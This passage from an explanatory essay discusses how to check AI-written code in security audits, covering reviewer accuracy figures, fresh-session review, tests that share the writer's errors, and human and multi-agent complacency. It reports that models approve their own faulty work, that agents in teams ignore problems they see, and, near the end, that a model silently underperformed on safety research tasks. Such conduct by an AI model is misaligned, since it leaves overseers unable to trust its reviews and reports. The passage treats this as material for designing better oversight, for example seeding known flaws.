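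The matching program may have scored Claude's reviews too low, because it compared them with answers in Korean and Claude wrote 20 of its first 30 reviews in English. Claude also planted the errors on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how well it finds the mistakes it makes by accident, which is what a team that uses AI to write code needs to know.

Claude and GPT-5.4 were about equally useful on code alone. Claude's fresh reviews had 47% precision and 37% recall, compared with 36% and 40% for GPT-5.4. Some of the other models' false alarms were claims that a feature or tool didn't exist, apparently because of gaps in the models' knowledge.

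The models in the Echo comparison had little overlap in their findings, which is another reason to use more than one. Xiang's results suggest choosing the second model for its ability, since a weaker reviewer can do more harm than good. A team could test this on its own code by recording which real flaws each reviewer misses, as long as it keeps separate records for AI-written and human-written code.

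Reviewing in a fresh session is easy, but the evidence that it helps is weak. It might help because a model may defend decisions it made earlier in the same conversation. In Song's experiment, Claude had 32% precision and 27% recall in a fresh session, compared with 26% and 28% in the conversation where it had written the work. The difference in the score combining precision and recall wasn't significant. A second review in the original conversation did significantly worse than a fresh one. In Reddy and colleagues' study, models approved nearly a third of their own faulty conversions even though they judged them in separate calls, so a fresh session alone is not enough.

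### Tests from outside the writer

A test that runs the code doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion. In feedback to 1Password, Anthropic recommended checking patches more by running them than by reading them, with experts as the final reviewers for now. Machine-checked proofs can cover every input, if someone has stated the right property to prove.

A test that checks too little can pass a faulty patch. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) collects 112 past bugs, along with tests that the original developers added when they fixed them. One bug made PHP's `range` function crash when given a number and an empty list. A patch that rejected every input of mixed types would stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests, but it would also reject valid combinations of a number and a text string. Only the developers' new test catches this mistake.

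In the experiments, the share of patches that stopped the known crash rose by about 20% when the agent had detailed instructions for building and testing C and C++ projects. The instructions didn't improve performance on the developers' tests, and newer models did only slightly better on those tests than older ones. Agents seem to be improving faster at passing the test they can see than at making complete repairs.

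A patch to a proof circuit could fail in the same two ways. It might block one forged proof but allow another, which leaves a soundness bug, or it might reject proofs from honest users, which creates a completeness bug. So the team needs to test the patch with valid inputs and with dishonest provers other than the one in the original report.

External tests are also much less useful if the model that wrote the code writes them too. Suppose a model writes the vault from the earlier example as if every division should round down. Its withdrawal code is faulty, but the code passes because the model's test also expects withdrawing 2 tokens to cost 0 shares. An AI reviewer that trusts the test then has a reason to judge the code correct. The team can avoid this by having someone else write down the rounding rule, preferably before the model writes any code.

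### When each reviewer relies on the others

Adding a human reviewer should help, but a clean AI report might make that person less careful. Suppose 100 AI-written changes are flawed, and a careful person working alone would miss 30 of them. An AI reviewer goes first and misses 60. If the person then catches 70% of those, 18 remain. But if the clean reports make the person less careful and they catch only 40%, 36 remain, which is six more than if the person had worked without the AI reviewer.

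The figures are made up, and nobody seems to know how large this effect is in cryptographic audits. Some people are also poor at checking AI-written code. Elsayed and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers who used AI assistants wrote less secure code and had trouble spotting vulnerabilities in the AI's output.

Human sign-off can be expensive too. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that, for complicated flaws, someone who understands the code well enough to approve a patch could often have written a good one. This seems plausible for a soundness bug, where most of the work is understanding what the circuit must enforce. The argument is less convincing when the AI supplies many simple fixes, or when a patch comes with a proof and the expert only has to read the statement being proved. Quick approval from someone who hasn't understood the patch saves money but adds little evidence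 that the patch works.

Teams of AI agents can also check less carefully than a single agent. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues studied agents on software and consulting tasks and traced much of the difference in safety to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team checked less and were more likely to ignore problems they saw or pass them on.

Agents that expect each other to do the checking could cancel out the benefit of extra reviewers. If one careful agent misses 20% of flaws, three equally careful agents that make unrelated mistakes would together miss fewer than 1%. But if each of the three relies on the others and misses 60%, together they would miss about 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), slightly more than the careful agent alone.

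Srinivasan and colleagues found that group chats and having the agents criticize each other's work didn't reliably solve the problem. Putting one agent in charge of safety helped, and so did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. They didn't study audits, but someone who splits a codebase among many agents could likewise make one agent responsible for the connections between modules, which might otherwise be nobody's job.

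An AI auditor may also do worse work without saying so. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did this on some safety research tasks. The team can check for this, and for carelessness by people or agents, by occasionally adding a known flaw to a private copy of the code and seeing whether anyone reports it. The reviewers shouldn't know which copy contains the flaw, and the flaw should resemble mistakes made by the AI that writes the team's code.
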